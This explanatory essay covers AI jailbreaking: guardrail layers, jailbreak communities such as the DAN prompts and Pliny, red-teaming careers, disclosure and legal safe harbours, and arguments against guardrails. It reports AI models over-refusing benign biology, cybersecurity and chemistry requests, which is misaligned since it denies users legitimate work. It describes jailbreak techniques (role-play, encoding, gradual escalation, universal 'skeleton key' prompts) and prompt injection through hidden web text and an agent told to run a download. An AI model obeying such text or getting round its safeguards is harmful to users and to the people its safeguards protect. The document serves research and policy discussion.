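# Why people jailbreak AI models: finding security holes and bypassing guardrails seen as excessive

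## Guardrails, jailbreaks and the people who attempt them

Jailbreaking an AI model means wording prompts (written instructions) to get past its guardrails. Guardrails are the measures, inside the model or around it, that its developer uses to block certain outputs. The models are mostly large language models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which write text and computer code in reply to prompts. People have attempted jailbreaks since the first weeks after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Some do it as paid security work, some out of curiosity, and some because a refusal annoyed them.

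### The layers a request passes through

*Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) reported that in early 2023 ChatGPT would not explain how to pick a lock. A refusal like that usually comes from the innermost guardrail, refusal training. Developers first train a model on a vast body of text, after which it can continue almost any text, harmful or not. Then they train it again, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and the training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The model learns to refuse requests where the raters prefer a refusal.

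An early experiment shows how much this training achieves on its own. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, put 390 questions that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited to six models, at first without any jailbreak. ChatGPT answered 41% of them, while Dolly, a freely downloadable model without this training, answered 86%. The questions covered legal and financial advice as well as crime, and the models gave the advice much more readily, so 41% overstates how often ChatGPT helped with anything dangerous. When the researchers added jailbreak prompts from the internet before the same questions, ChatGPT's average rose to about 69%, and the most effective prompt got an answer nearly every time.

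In addition to training the model, the developer gives it standing instructions before every conversation, including what to decline. Users normally do not see these instructions, called the system prompt, though Anthropic publishes its own. Because the instructions reach the model as words, just as the user's request does, a user can try to argue with them. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* describes the whole arrangement as "words guarding words".

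A safety classifier is a smaller AI system, separate from the model, that checks requests and answers and blocks those it scores as dangerous. Because it is separate, it can catch what refusal training misses. If a user gets the model to explain lockpicking by having it play a character in a story, a classifier that checks the finished answer still detects the lockpicking. Early versions did little. Shen and colleagues tested three filters on their jailbreak prompts, and the best lowered the success rate by nine percentage points. Later ones do far better, according to the developers' own figures. Kumari reports in *Explained* that in Anthropic's tests with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, classifiers lowered the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. She also reports that OpenAI is developing classifiers that read the model's internal signals while it writes an answer and can stop it midway.

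Setting a classifier's threshold is hard because many requests are dual use, meaning that the same answer can serve harmless or harmful ends. A programmer who asks a model to find the flaws in a piece of code may want to repair it or to break into it. When Anthropic redeployed its model Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, it explained that it deliberately blocks a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls the safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wider margin produces more false positives, which are harmless requests that a guardrail blocks. Refusal training has a similar drawback, over-refusal, which is a model's tendency to turn down harmless requests. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a set of test questions, measures over-refusal by pairing every malicious prompt with a benign one on a similar subject and counting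 how often the model refuses the benign one.

The remaining layers concern the user more than the request. Developers can limit some capabilities to customers whose identity they have verified, and they can check stored conversations for signs of misuse. OpenAI told Metz in 2023 that it warns or suspends people who persistently push its models to break its rules, and may ban them. Enforcement seems to have been inconsistent, at least in that period. Pliny the Prompter, a pseudonymous user who is probably the best-known jailbreaker, told VentureBeat (2024) about receiving many warnings but never a ban.

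Developers layer these measures because each one can be bypassed. The International AI Safety Report (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this strategy defence-in-depth. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* illustrates it with the usual picture of stacked slices of Swiss cheese, in which the solid part of one slice covers the hole in the next. Sophisticated attackers in tests still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts, according to the same International AI Safety Report.

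### What counts as a jailbreak

Developers build these models to follow instructions, including odd and unfamiliar ones, but also to refuse some of them, and jailbreaks exploit that tension. Kumari lists the common approaches as asking the model to play a role, disguising the request in code or another language, and starting with innocent questions and moving towards the blocked one over several exchanges. A model's output also varies from one run to the next, so a prompt that fails once may work on a later try.

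Jailbreaks differ in how many blocked requests they unlock. One may extract a single answer and never work again, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of requests with one technique. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biological weapons or hacking. FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks, assembled from publicly documented techniques, against each of four leading models. It found 448 universal jailbreaks on xAI's Grok 4.5, 249 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none on Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. However, AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that did get GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. A jailbreak that unlocks many requests is not necessarily dangerous.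 Anthropic also considers capability gain, which is what a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools already allow. A technique that unlocks only what any search engine would turn up provides no capability gain.

People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants the blocked output. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim: somebody else plants hostile text in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model treats the text as an instruction. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, gave Metz a harmless example. He added a line to his own web page, in white letters on a white background, claiming a fictional evil AI as one of his notable friends. A day or two later, Microsoft's Bing chatbot repeated the claim. The technique is more dangerous when a model can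 act. Willison describes a 2024 demonstration in which a web page contained an instruction for Claude, which was operating a computer, to download a program and run it.

Simon Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", complained that people kept using it to mean jailbreaking. By his definition, which *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes, an attack is prompt injection only if the application joins trusted text written by its developer to untrusted text from somewhere else. Not everyone follows this distinction. Pillar Security points out that two standard catalogues of attacks, from OWASP and MITRE, list jailbreaking under prompt injection, and Shen and colleagues use "prompt injection" for one of the tricks inside jailbreak prompts. Readers of the older literature therefore have to check which meaning a writer intends.

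Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, with or without the developer's invitation. The term comes from the military, where planners tested a strategy by having colleagues play the enemy. Jailbreaking is one technique for red teaming, though a red teamer may never use it. Because red teaming is defined by its purpose, jailbreaking a chatbot just to get a dirty limerick doesn't count.

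Retraining a model is different from jailbreaking it. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, a user can train away the refusals and leave out the classifiers, so no guardrails remain to bypass. The developer can't see this happen or ban the user for it. IISD's summary of the 2026 International AI Safety Report notes that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace, and the 2025 update put these models less than a year behind the best closed ones. Jailbreaking therefore matters most for the newest closed models, whose abilities open-weight models don't yet match.

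### How the scene grew

The word "jailbreak" comes from owners of early iPhones, who "jailbroke" them to install software that Apple did not allow. People raced to break each new release of Apple's system. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society told Metz that the habit goes back further, to the phone phreaks who learned to manipulate the telephone network from the 1950s on. The comparison with phones is loose, because a jailbroken phone stays jailbroken until its owner updates it, while a jailbreak prompt changes nothing in the model and has to work again in each conversation.

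Shen and colleagues, who have given the fullest account of the first year, gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts that users posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, the chat platform Discord and websites, and in public datasets. In the most famous family of prompts, users ask ChatGPT to play a character named DAN, for "Do Anything Now", who has no rules to obey. The earliest example in their data appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023, and within about a month variants had spread to other Reddit forums and to Discord. A forum devoted to jailbreaking ChatGPT gained 12,800 members in its first six months.

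Alex Albert, then a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, started the website Jailbreak Chat in early 2023 to collect jailbreak prompts. According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), anyone could submit a prompt, which went up after a brief check, and logged-in users voted for prompts that worked and against those that failed, so that the most reliable rose to the top. On 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, Albert announced a jailbreak for it, and over 1.4 million people viewed his post. Earlier that day OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had written that "democratized red teaming" was one reason the company released its models. On 30 June, in *Anthropic's first prompt engineer* (2023), Albert told his newsletter's readers that he had joined Anthropic, one of the companies whose restrictions jailbreakers try to get around. He now leads the team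 there that helps software developers use Claude, according to AI Engineer's *Alex Albert*. Shen and colleagues found no new prompts on Jailbreak Chat after May 2023, while *JailbreaksOverTime* has it running into 2024. Both can be right if the site stayed online without new prompts.

Much of the early exchange took place out of public view. Shen and colleagues found six Discord servers with channels for sharing prompts, the oldest with material from December 2022. The people behind one family of prompts asked Discord members not to share them on public platforms, for fear of detection, and the prompts took 142 days to reach Reddit. Pliny's server, BASI PROMPT1NG, aimed instead to teach newcomers. VentureBeat dates its founding to May 2023, which is hard to reconcile with Pliny's claim in the same interview to have started jailbreaking only about nine months before the interview, in the second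 half of 2023. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on the morning of 13 May 2024, and Pliny posted a working jailbreak four hours later.

By 2026 companies had drawn much of this activity into paid and organised channels. Anthropic opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform through which outsiders report security flaws. Gray Swan (2026), a security firm that runs continuing jailbreak and prompt-injection contests, has more than 23,000 red teamers in its community by its own count, though membership is a poor measure of how many take part. As a rough comparison, Shen and colleagues found 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak in all of 2023.

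### Who attempts jailbreaks

Hobbyists jailbreak models for the pleasure of solving a puzzle. Albert told VentureBeat in March 2023 that he started because it was "a fun thing to do", and he compared a successful prompt to unlocking the next level of a video game.

Invited and paid testers attack a model with its developer's consent. Some work under contract before a release, as OpenAI's red teamers did for months before GPT-4. Others enter contests or take part in a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses within a stated scope.

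Academics study jailbreaks to measure how well guardrails resist them, and publish the results. Shen and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI and four other organisations, one of which had replied by the time the researchers submitted their paper.

Other users want one blocked output and have no interest in the technique. Pliny's GPT-4o prompt let people generate explicit song lyrics or have the model interpret an X-ray. These users are the hardest to study because someone who copies a prompt and gets the answer has no reason to post anything. Even among the accounts that did post jailbreaks in the 2023 data, 79% shared only one.

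The last group sells to criminals. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) mentions underground marketplaces with ready-made AI tools that reduce the skill needed for an attack. AI Frontiers writes that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks.

One person can belong to several of these groups, at once or over time. Albert went from jailbreaking as a hobby to working for an AI developer within months. Pliny posted jailbreaks for anyone to copy and also did red teaming under contract. Riedl, the professor, once used a jailbreak because ChatGPT would not predict the winner of a college basketball tournament. A single jailbreak is therefore poor evidence of what a person wants from jailbreaking in general.

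There are three main positions on whether people should jailbreak AI models. Security researchers argue that the weaknesses exist even if nobody discusses them, and that a crowd of outsiders will find more of them, and sooner, than a developer's own staff. *Report #5* (Albert, 2023) compares a thousand people writing jailbreaks with ten researchers in a laboratory. Those who reject the restrictions argue that guardrails block a great deal that is harmless or useful, and some of them, including Pliny, add that the filters barely work and that developers should remove them. Developers argue that a capable model can give real help with serious crimes, that preventing this means blocking some harmless requests too, and that people who find a way past the guardrails should report it to the company.

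## The case for jailbreaking as security research

Security researchers who defend jailbreaking argue that outsiders will eventually find the flaws in a guardrail, so the first to find them should be someone who will report them. They see a guardrail as a security control, like a lock or a password check, that people will try to defeat. Its builders test it against the attacks they have thought of. It fails against attacks they missed, which are hard for them to find because they share the same assumptions about how people will use the system.

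Outsiders' findings about early chatbots support this. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists weaknesses that people outside the companies found after release. They got past some guardrails by writing requests in languages with little training text, and past others by persuasion. They also found that customers could remove a model's refusals by retraining it through the developer's own service, without the developer detecting it. In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, a winner of the challenge at DEF CON, a large hacking convention in Las Vegas, calls guardrails "brittle". The U.S. Copyright Office (2024), which studied guardrails for a ruling on researchers' legal position, cites a test from early 2023 in which OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing content (text meant to trick people out of passwords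 or money), even though the testers used no jailbreak.

Researchers add that a ban on testing mainly deters people who follow rules. Longpre and colleagues warn that criminals exploit weaknesses that the rules discourage honest researchers from studying. They also distrust testing arranged by developers themselves, because the company chooses whom to invite and outsiders can seldom reproduce the results in its internal reports. They quote a statement in which the Ada Lovelace Institute and other civil society groups objected to letting companies "mark their own homework".

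The case for jailbreaking as security research doesn't depend on the guardrail being wrong. A researcher may break a model's refusal to help with malware because they want that refusal to hold.

### A jailbreaker by profession

Valen Tagliabue, whom the Guardian profiled in April 2026, came to this work from psychology. According to HackAPrompt, which runs jailbreak contests, he took up red teaming in 2023 and won the first edition of its contest. He later won Anthropic's competition to defeat its safety classifiers, where he was the first to beat all eight challenges. He now works full-time as a red-teaming researcher for leading developers. HackAPrompt tells his story to advertise red teaming as a career, so it has no reason to emphasize failures.

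The Anthropic contest illustrates the researchers' case. A developer can't use an average, such as the 4.4% success rate in Anthropic's own tests, to predict what one skilled and patient person will manage, and that is the person it has to worry about. Because Anthropic ran the contest, Tagliabue's successful attempts went to the company that could act on them.

His background also suits the work, because jailbreaking involves framing, tone and the order of questions, whereas testing ordinary software involves looking for mistakes in code. Tagliabue studies model behaviour for other purposes too. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) examines how one might measure an AI system's welfare, if it has any. In one experiment, models moved through four virtual rooms of letters and chose which to read. One room held topics matching the model's stated preferences,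 and the others held coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism and belittling remarks. The models' choices often matched their stated preferences, though more so for some models than for others, and Tagliabue and Dung remain unsure whether they measured welfare at all. They regard the work partly as ethology, the study of animal behaviour, and call more research on AI welfare urgent.

The job psychologically strains testers in a way that testing ordinary software seldom does. Someone who checks whether a model will produce abuse or instructions for violence succeeds only when it does, and then has to read the output closely enough to judge whether it is genuine. The work can also take up most of a tester's time. Joey Melo, a penetration tester (someone whom companies pay to break into their systems), told SecurityWeek that he spent a month on little besides one jailbreak contest. He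 won every level, later solved all 39 challenges in HackAPrompt's second contest, and became a full-time AI red teamer in June 2025.

### How far a jailbreak resembles a software flaw

Software security has an established routine, called coordinated disclosure, for well-meaning outsiders. A researcher reports a weakness privately and publishes it only after the maker has had time to fix it. Suppose a customer finds that changing a number in the address of a shop's web page shows her other people's orders. She looks at only as many orders as she needs to prove the problem, deletes her copies and writes to the company. They agree on a waiting period, usually 90 days. The shop's programmers fix the check that let her through, she confirms that the trick no longer works, and she publishes an account that other programmers can learn from.

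Jailbreakers can follow almost the same disclosure practice as security researchers. They can do only what is needed to prove a flaw exists, report it, and wait a while before publishing it. The developer is then expected to fix the flaw by a known date, which is much harder.

A jailbreak exposes no faulty line of code to correct. When the U.S. Copyright Office considered whether jailbreak prompts bypass guardrails in a technical sense, it found no sign that AI systems process them differently from other prompts. A system processes a question about malware inside a role-play the same way as a question about gardening, but the guardrail misclassifies it. Statistical guardrails misclassify some requests even when nobody is attacking, so one successful jailbreak may be luck. A useful report therefore has to include how often the prompt works, because a single demonstration isn't enough.

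A fix may also block only the wording in the report. The developer can train the model to refuse that prompt, or train a classifier to catch it, and still miss a paraphrase. In their second experiment, Tagliabue and Dung gave models a questionnaire about well-being and found that the answers generally changed when the prompts were varied without changing their meaning. The experiment did not involve refusals, but if answers shift this easily with wording, a developer will struggle to repair guardrails one wording at a time. This makes the purpose of the 90 days unclear. If a researcher publishes the technique after a narrow fix, attackers can adapt it, but waiting for a complete fix may mean never publishing.

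A jailbreak's severity depends on what it gets the model to do. The shop's flaw exposes customers' orders no matter who exploits it, but Shen and colleagues tried the same jailbreak prompts on 13 kinds of prohibited request, from malware to political lobbying. The U.S. Copyright Office, which reviewed this study among others, noted that the researchers' techniques hardly varied with the subject. A report that describes only the technique therefore leaves out most of what the developer needs to judge how urgent the problem is.

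If the developer fixes the problem broadly instead, the fix will also block some harmless requests, whereas the correction to the shop's website doesn't inconvenience honest customers. The U.S. Copyright Office cites a test in which NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from the chipmaker Nvidia, blocked 97% to 99% of harmful requests but also 2% to 5% of helpful ones. The test used only 200 requests, but at a rate of 2%, the toolkit would block 20,000 of every million harmless requests.

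### What testers risk

Most jailbreaking violates the terms of service that users agree to when they open an account. When Longpre and colleagues compared these terms in early 2024, those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited jailbreaking. The same companies often expressed general support for outside research (OpenAI invites reports from "hackers acting in good faith"), but they did not make clear which tests researchers could run without risking their accounts. Longpre and colleagues reported that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts over public-interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the people involved.

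In one public case, Reid Southen, an artist and a co-author of the safe harbour paper, investigated whether Midjourney's image generator reproduces copyrighted pictures. Midjourney banned him, then the two further accounts he opened to finish the work, and kept his subscription fees. He still finished, and the U.S. Copyright Office pointed this out when it questioned how much the bans had hindered him.

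Account bans may still shape what people study. According to Longpre and colleagues, researchers gravitated to Meta's Llama 2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines without risking an account. Some chose milder attacks than the ones that worried them, or shared results only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among the paper's authors and their colleagues, all of whom had gone ahead with such research. It leaves out anyone who gave up, so the deterrent could be larger than they describe. The U.S. Copyright Office found many studies of commercial models in which the researchers reported no trouble. It also found one in which they dropped Baidu's chatbot Ernie from their main experiment, partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated jailbreak attempts.

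Researchers are less likely to be sued than banned, but a lawsuit is worse. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law, lets companies sue over unauthorised access to a computer, and many violations are also crimes. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research. That policy covers people who test for a "security flaw or vulnerability", and a jailbreak that produces racist text or a false medical claim may not count as one. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that the department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Some tests would be illegal whatever the developer promised, because in some places generating certain images is a crime, whatever the purpose.

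Researchers also feared section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years. In the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one to cover research into bias in generative AI, and supporters wanted to extend it to other harmful outputs. The Department of Justice and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research. The Hacking Policy Council (2024), which represented security interests in the proceeding, cited the large number of people who had signed a letter on the subject as evidence that the law was likely to deter them.

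The U.S. Copyright Office recommended against the exemption in October 2024, on grounds that partly helped the researchers. It concluded that jailbreak prompts probably do not count as circumvention, because a guardrail lets through an almost endless variety of prompts rather than requiring a particular piece of information, as a password check does. It also concluded that opening a new account after a ban and using the usual ways around limits on how fast a user may send requests do not count. It added that an exemption might do harm by implying that similar conduct without one was illegal. In its view, the researchers' real obstacle was the developers' control over their own services, which copyright law could not remove.

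NTIA, a US telecommunications agency that the Copyright Office must consult, supported an exemption. It agreed about accounts and request limits but thought that a jailbreak could count as circumvention if it extracted a system prompt that the model was trained not to reveal. The Office was not persuaded. In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra argue that a researcher could now dismiss a legal threat under section 1201 over a jailbreak as bogus, but that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act remains a risk. Geiger spoke for the Hacking Policy Council at the hearing. The Office has since opened the next round, and petitions for new exemptions are due by 24 August 2026.

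### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise not to ban or sue researchers who test in good faith under stated rules. Several developers had one by 2024, mostly for conventional security problems such as access to other people's accounts. Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two broader commitments. Under the legal commitment, a developer would not sue over research that followed its disclosure rules, even if the research produced outputs that its usage policy prohibits. Under the technical commitment, it would try not to penalise researchers' accounts, hear appeals openly and restore accounts closed by mistake.

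The technical commitment is harder to carry out, because a researcher's prompts can look like a criminal's. Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers let universities and nonprofit organisations vet researchers and give them access through the organisations' keys. The developer could then trace any misuse to the organisation responsible for that researcher.

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre then took the idea to policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), arguing that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for a stronger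 system for outsiders to disclose flaws in general-purpose AI.

HackerOne cites that paper among the recommendations behind its own safe harbour for AI research, announced in January (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that run programmes on its platform can adopt the safe harbour as a standard text. It explicitly covers attempts to bypass safety measures, and a company that adopts it promises not to sue researchers and to support them if someone else does. The company should not decide alone what counts as good faith, and it cannot withdraw the protection afterwards. But adoption is voluntary, and each company still decides which of its systems people may test. The central promise also concerns legal action, whereas the risk researchers have actually faced is losing their accounts.

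### When "research" is an excuse

One objection to all these protections is that anyone caught jailbreaking a model can claim to have been doing research. Intentions are hard to check and often mixed. Melo, for example, describes his work as fun. Supporters of safe harbours reply that a developer or a court can look at conduct instead. Longpre and colleagues would protect anyone who could show afterwards that they had followed the rules.

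Following or breaking several of those rules leaves evidence. A private report has a date, which anyone can compare with the date of publication. Pliny's same-day jailbreak for GPT-4o would fail this test whatever Pliny's reasons were. The developer can also partly judge a researcher's restraint in testing, because it usually has a record of the conversation. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic expects researchers to do only the minimum needed to prove a weakness, and to coordinate with the company before they publish. A user who proves that a model will write malicious code and then asks for ten improved versions has done more than that minimum.

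Restraint in publishing is the easiest to judge, though researchers disagree on how much they should exercise. In studies the U.S. Copyright Office reviewed, some researchers withheld the harmful outputs or shortened them and printed only a few examples, while one paper included four complete outputs in an appendix. HackAPrompt released every submission from one of its contest tracks.

What a person does with the output is much harder to check. Someone can report a technique promptly, publish nothing and still keep the answers for private use, and neither the developer nor a court may ever learn of it. The conduct test also applies after the event, whereas a developer can ban someone in the middle of the work. So although the test answers the claim that "research" excuses everything, it gives a developer little help in deciding whether to allow a suspicious request when it arrives.

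Vetting people in advance would help with that decision, but it would exclude those without institutional backing. Tagliabue might have been excluded when he started in 2023, with a background in psychology rather than computer security. Contest organisers gave him permission to attack models without asking who he was, but they chose the targets.

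## The case for bypassing guardrails that go too far

Some people bypass guardrails because they think the developer should never have blocked the answer, whereas researchers test guardrails to make them hold. In 2024, Pliny the Prompter, who now uses the name Pliny the Liberator, gave VentureBeat several reasons for jailbreaking models. Pliny dislikes being told no, considers guardrails "relatively fruitless", gets useful medical and financial analysis from jailbroken models, believes in freedom of information, and thinks that removing a model's "chains" might prevent a future conflict with sentient AI. Any of these reasons could be right even if the others are wrong, and they aren't all objections to the same guardrails.

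Critics of guardrails make six arguments that people often run together:

- Adults may decide for themselves what they ask for.
- Information should be free.
- Guardrails burden honest users, while attackers switch to another model.
- Restrictions make models less able and less creative.
- Guardrails block legitimate work in security, medicine or fiction.
- The model itself should be liberated.

Pliny holds all six views in some form. John V, Pliny's collaborator, mostly argues that guardrails are ineffective and hold models back. Both belong to BT6, which has 28 members. BT6's *Frontier AI Red Team* describes it as a hacker collective led by Pliny. Eric Hartford, who retrains open-weight models to refuse less, bases his case on the owner's freedom and on legitimate uses.

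David McCarthy, who led the Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak for nearly two years before its ban and now teaches jailbreaking, argues more modestly that it is a skill people can use ethically. He separates professionals who attack AI to fix it from jailbreakers, whose reasons he calls "too numerous to count". He also concedes that some users mainly want to subvert safety measures for the sake of it. Those users can still cite any of the six arguments, even though their motive is different.

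### Who decides what a user may ask

In his 2023 essay *Uncensored Models*, Hartford argues that a model running on a computer he owns should answer when he asks, just as his toaster toasts when he wants it to. He holds the user responsible for the consequences, as with a knife or a car. But ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's computers, so this argument from ownership doesn't entitle its users to an answer. Hartford largely accepts this. He thinks popular public chatbots should resist dangerous questions, and he defends running a different model rather than jailbreaking a company's.

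Pliny's version does apply to company-run chatbots. In a December 2025 interview (TWiT, *Intelligent Machines 849 transcript*, 2025), Pliny objects to developers acting as arbiters of "morality itself" and calls chatbots "exocortexes", external brains to which a billion people hand over part of their thinking. If a few companies run them, those companies' rules affect what people can easily find out or write, even where no law restricts it. Stephen Downes (2025), commenting on the interview, asked whether guardrails censor the people who use AI as well as the AI. Hartford makes a similar complaint about politics. He thinks models trained on ChatGPT's answers inherit American culture and a progressive bias, and that every group, religious or political, deserves its own model.

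However, an adult's consent covers only risks to that adult. VentureBeat asked Pliny about fake images of Taylor Swift that people had made with a jailbroken Microsoft tool. Pliny asked in reply whether the user, the model's maker or the model is responsible if someone requests a pop star drinking and the result looks like Swift. Swift had no say in the images, whoever is responsible. Pliny accepts limits elsewhere, telling TWiT that a romance with a chatbot may be harmless but that a chatbot encouraging suicide is "different territory".

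Users also can't always tell why a rule exists. In Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), a podcast conversation with Pliny and John V, Pliny compares some AI-assisted attacks to building a pyramid with a secret chamber, where each engineer works on one small part and none suspects anything. A developer that sees many conversations may therefore have a reason to block a request that looks innocent to the person making it.

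Critics can reply that users know things too, such as their own profession and purpose, and that when a company doesn't explain its rules, people can't tell which are for safety and which protect its image. Pliny wants developers to publish the hidden instructions they give their models, as food makers list ingredients. That would help users judge the rules. Until then, a user who doesn't know why a rule exists can only guess whether it is safe to ignore.

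### How free information should be

Pliny told TWiT that information "wants to be free", an old hacker slogan, and probably should be "in most cases". Hartford argues that wondering how to build a bomb is completely different from building one, and that the knowledge itself isn't illegal. But Pliny allows for a few exceptions without naming them, and Hartford says spreading bomb-making instructions is not a worthy goal for a public chatbot.

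Even companies that market their models as unrestricted keep some restrictions. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* covers Abliteration, a startup that advertises AI that "doesn't say no". A spokesperson said its models still won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm. So the practical dispute is over how many restrictions there should be and who chooses them.

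People who want few exceptions often say that the blocked information is available elsewhere. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing refusals from open-weight models, makes a related point in Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). He compares AI to a search engine, a tool that criminals will use, like everyone else, to find and process information.

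The comparison fails where a model adds expert help. Someone who finds a technical document through a search engine still has to understand it, notice what it leaves out and work out why an attempt failed. A capable model can help with all of that. Models can also encourage a user, which a library book can't do, and this worries Samuel Hunter, a scientist at the US counterterrorism research consortium NCITE, more. He described altered models that cheerfully praised a user's idea of building a bomb, and he imagined how that might affect someone with no other company.

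Still, Weidmann's comparison holds for many blocked requests, such as one from a crime writer who wants a summary of a widely read article on poisons. Whether a model's answer makes a user more capable depends on the subject, the model and what the user already knows, so the argument that the information is available elsewhere has to be made case by case.

Pliny would place controls in the physical world instead of on AI models. Pliny cites government restrictions on buying pseudoephedrine, a medicine used to make methamphetamine, and says the same approach should work for other dangers. This approach suits weapons that need scarce materials, but it doesn't help with malicious software, which an attacker can make with only a computer.

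### Whether attackers simply switch models

Pliny told Latent Space that any seasoned attacker blocked by one model will quickly switch to another. John V called classifiers and guardrails "lackluster ineffective controls" that get in the way of capable researchers. One of the hosts compared guardrails to airport pat-downs and called them "security theater", a phrase people often attribute to Pliny. Pliny broadly agreed, and said that good refusal scores help a company with publicity and business customers but have little to do with real-world safety.

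Pliny is describing seasoned attackers, and a guardrail that doesn't stop them can still be useful, because it may stop an angry teenager or someone who gives up after two refusals. An attacker who switches to an open-weight model also ends up with a weaker model than the best closed ones. Pliny concedes that this gap matters, having told TWiT that guardrails would be "a different story" if the leading developers were far ahead of open models.

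The best closed models are less than a year ahead of open models, and how useful that lead is depends on the danger. In software security it helps, because companies can use the stronger closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers with weaker models find them. Where nobody can repair the weakness, as with the human body's reaction to a poison, a guardrail on the leading model only delays misuse.

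The argument that attackers can easily switch models also creates a problem for people who use it to defend jailbreaking, because a novelist can download the same open-weight model as a criminal. Still, guardrails burden honest users, who are far more numerous and less determined. A nurse with one question probably won't spend a weekend setting up another model, as a criminal will. That is a good reason to make guardrails more accurate, but they can also stop people with harmful aims who would give up after a refusal.

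### Whether restrictions make models worse

Pliny claims that developers lock down certain subjects "at the expense of capability and creativity", and calls the result lobotomisation. Pliny told Latent Space that models from developers who care less about guardrails seem to do better on benchmarks for their size, but named no developers and gave no figures. Developers also differ in their training data, methods and budgets, so even if the pattern were clear, guardrails might not be the cause.

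Pliny applies the charge to both safety classifiers and refusal training, but only refusal training changes the model itself and so could plausibly damage it. A classifier can block a good answer, but it can't make the answers it lets through duller.

Jailbreaking would not repair that damage, though, because a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters. When a jailbreak produces a good answer, the ability must have survived the training. Pliny seems to recognise this, having said of one blocked chemistry answer that Claude's developer had trained the model on the information and "It's there." Abliteration claims that removing the refusals from GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, left its reasoning and coding abilities unchanged. The company is a seller and meant this as reassurance, but if the claim is true, the refusals weren't limiting those abilities.

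The complaint about creativity is more convincing, because a model that avoids cruelty would plausibly write a feeble villain. But Pliny and John V also blame choices that developers could reverse without removing any guardrails. John V mentions settings that make a model's output more predictable, and Pliny, who thinks most users would prefer something freer, regrets that developers steer their models towards office work.

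### Legitimate work, and how much a bypass opens

Pliny's best example of blocked work is a man who, as Pliny remembers it, taught chemistry at a large university and ran a nonprofit for AI agents that do chemistry research. He could no longer use Claude because its classifier kept blocking his harmless requests. He tagged Pliny on X, and Pliny jailbroke Claude to get him the information. Only Pliny's account is public, but similar complaints are common. According to Gizmodo, many customers said Claude Fable 5 refused benign questions about biology and cybersecurity. Hartford argues that a fiction writer may need characters who torture and murder, as in *Game of Thrones*, and that erotic role-play is legal whether or not anybody approves of it.

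Developers mostly accept that blocking such work is a drawback, which makes this the least contested of the six arguments. But a bypass rarely disables only the rule that the user objects to. GZERO Media's *An explosive ChatGPT hack* reports that a jailbreaker called Amadon, who got instructions for explosives out of ChatGPT, said that afterwards there was "no limit to what you can ask for". Pliny specialises in universal jailbreaks and calls them skeleton keys. To check that one works, Pliny likes to ask for a methamphetamine recipe, because the answer is easy to verify. If Pliny then posts the prompt so that people can write better song lyrics, everyone who copies it gets a prompt that has already produced a drug recipe.

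Some bypasses are narrower. Willison notes that Anthropic described one jailbreak of its model Claude Mythos as potentially "narrow, non-universal". A narrow jailbreak could get the model to answer the chemist's question without unlocking much else, but someone who copies a prompt from the internet can't easily tell how much it unlocks.

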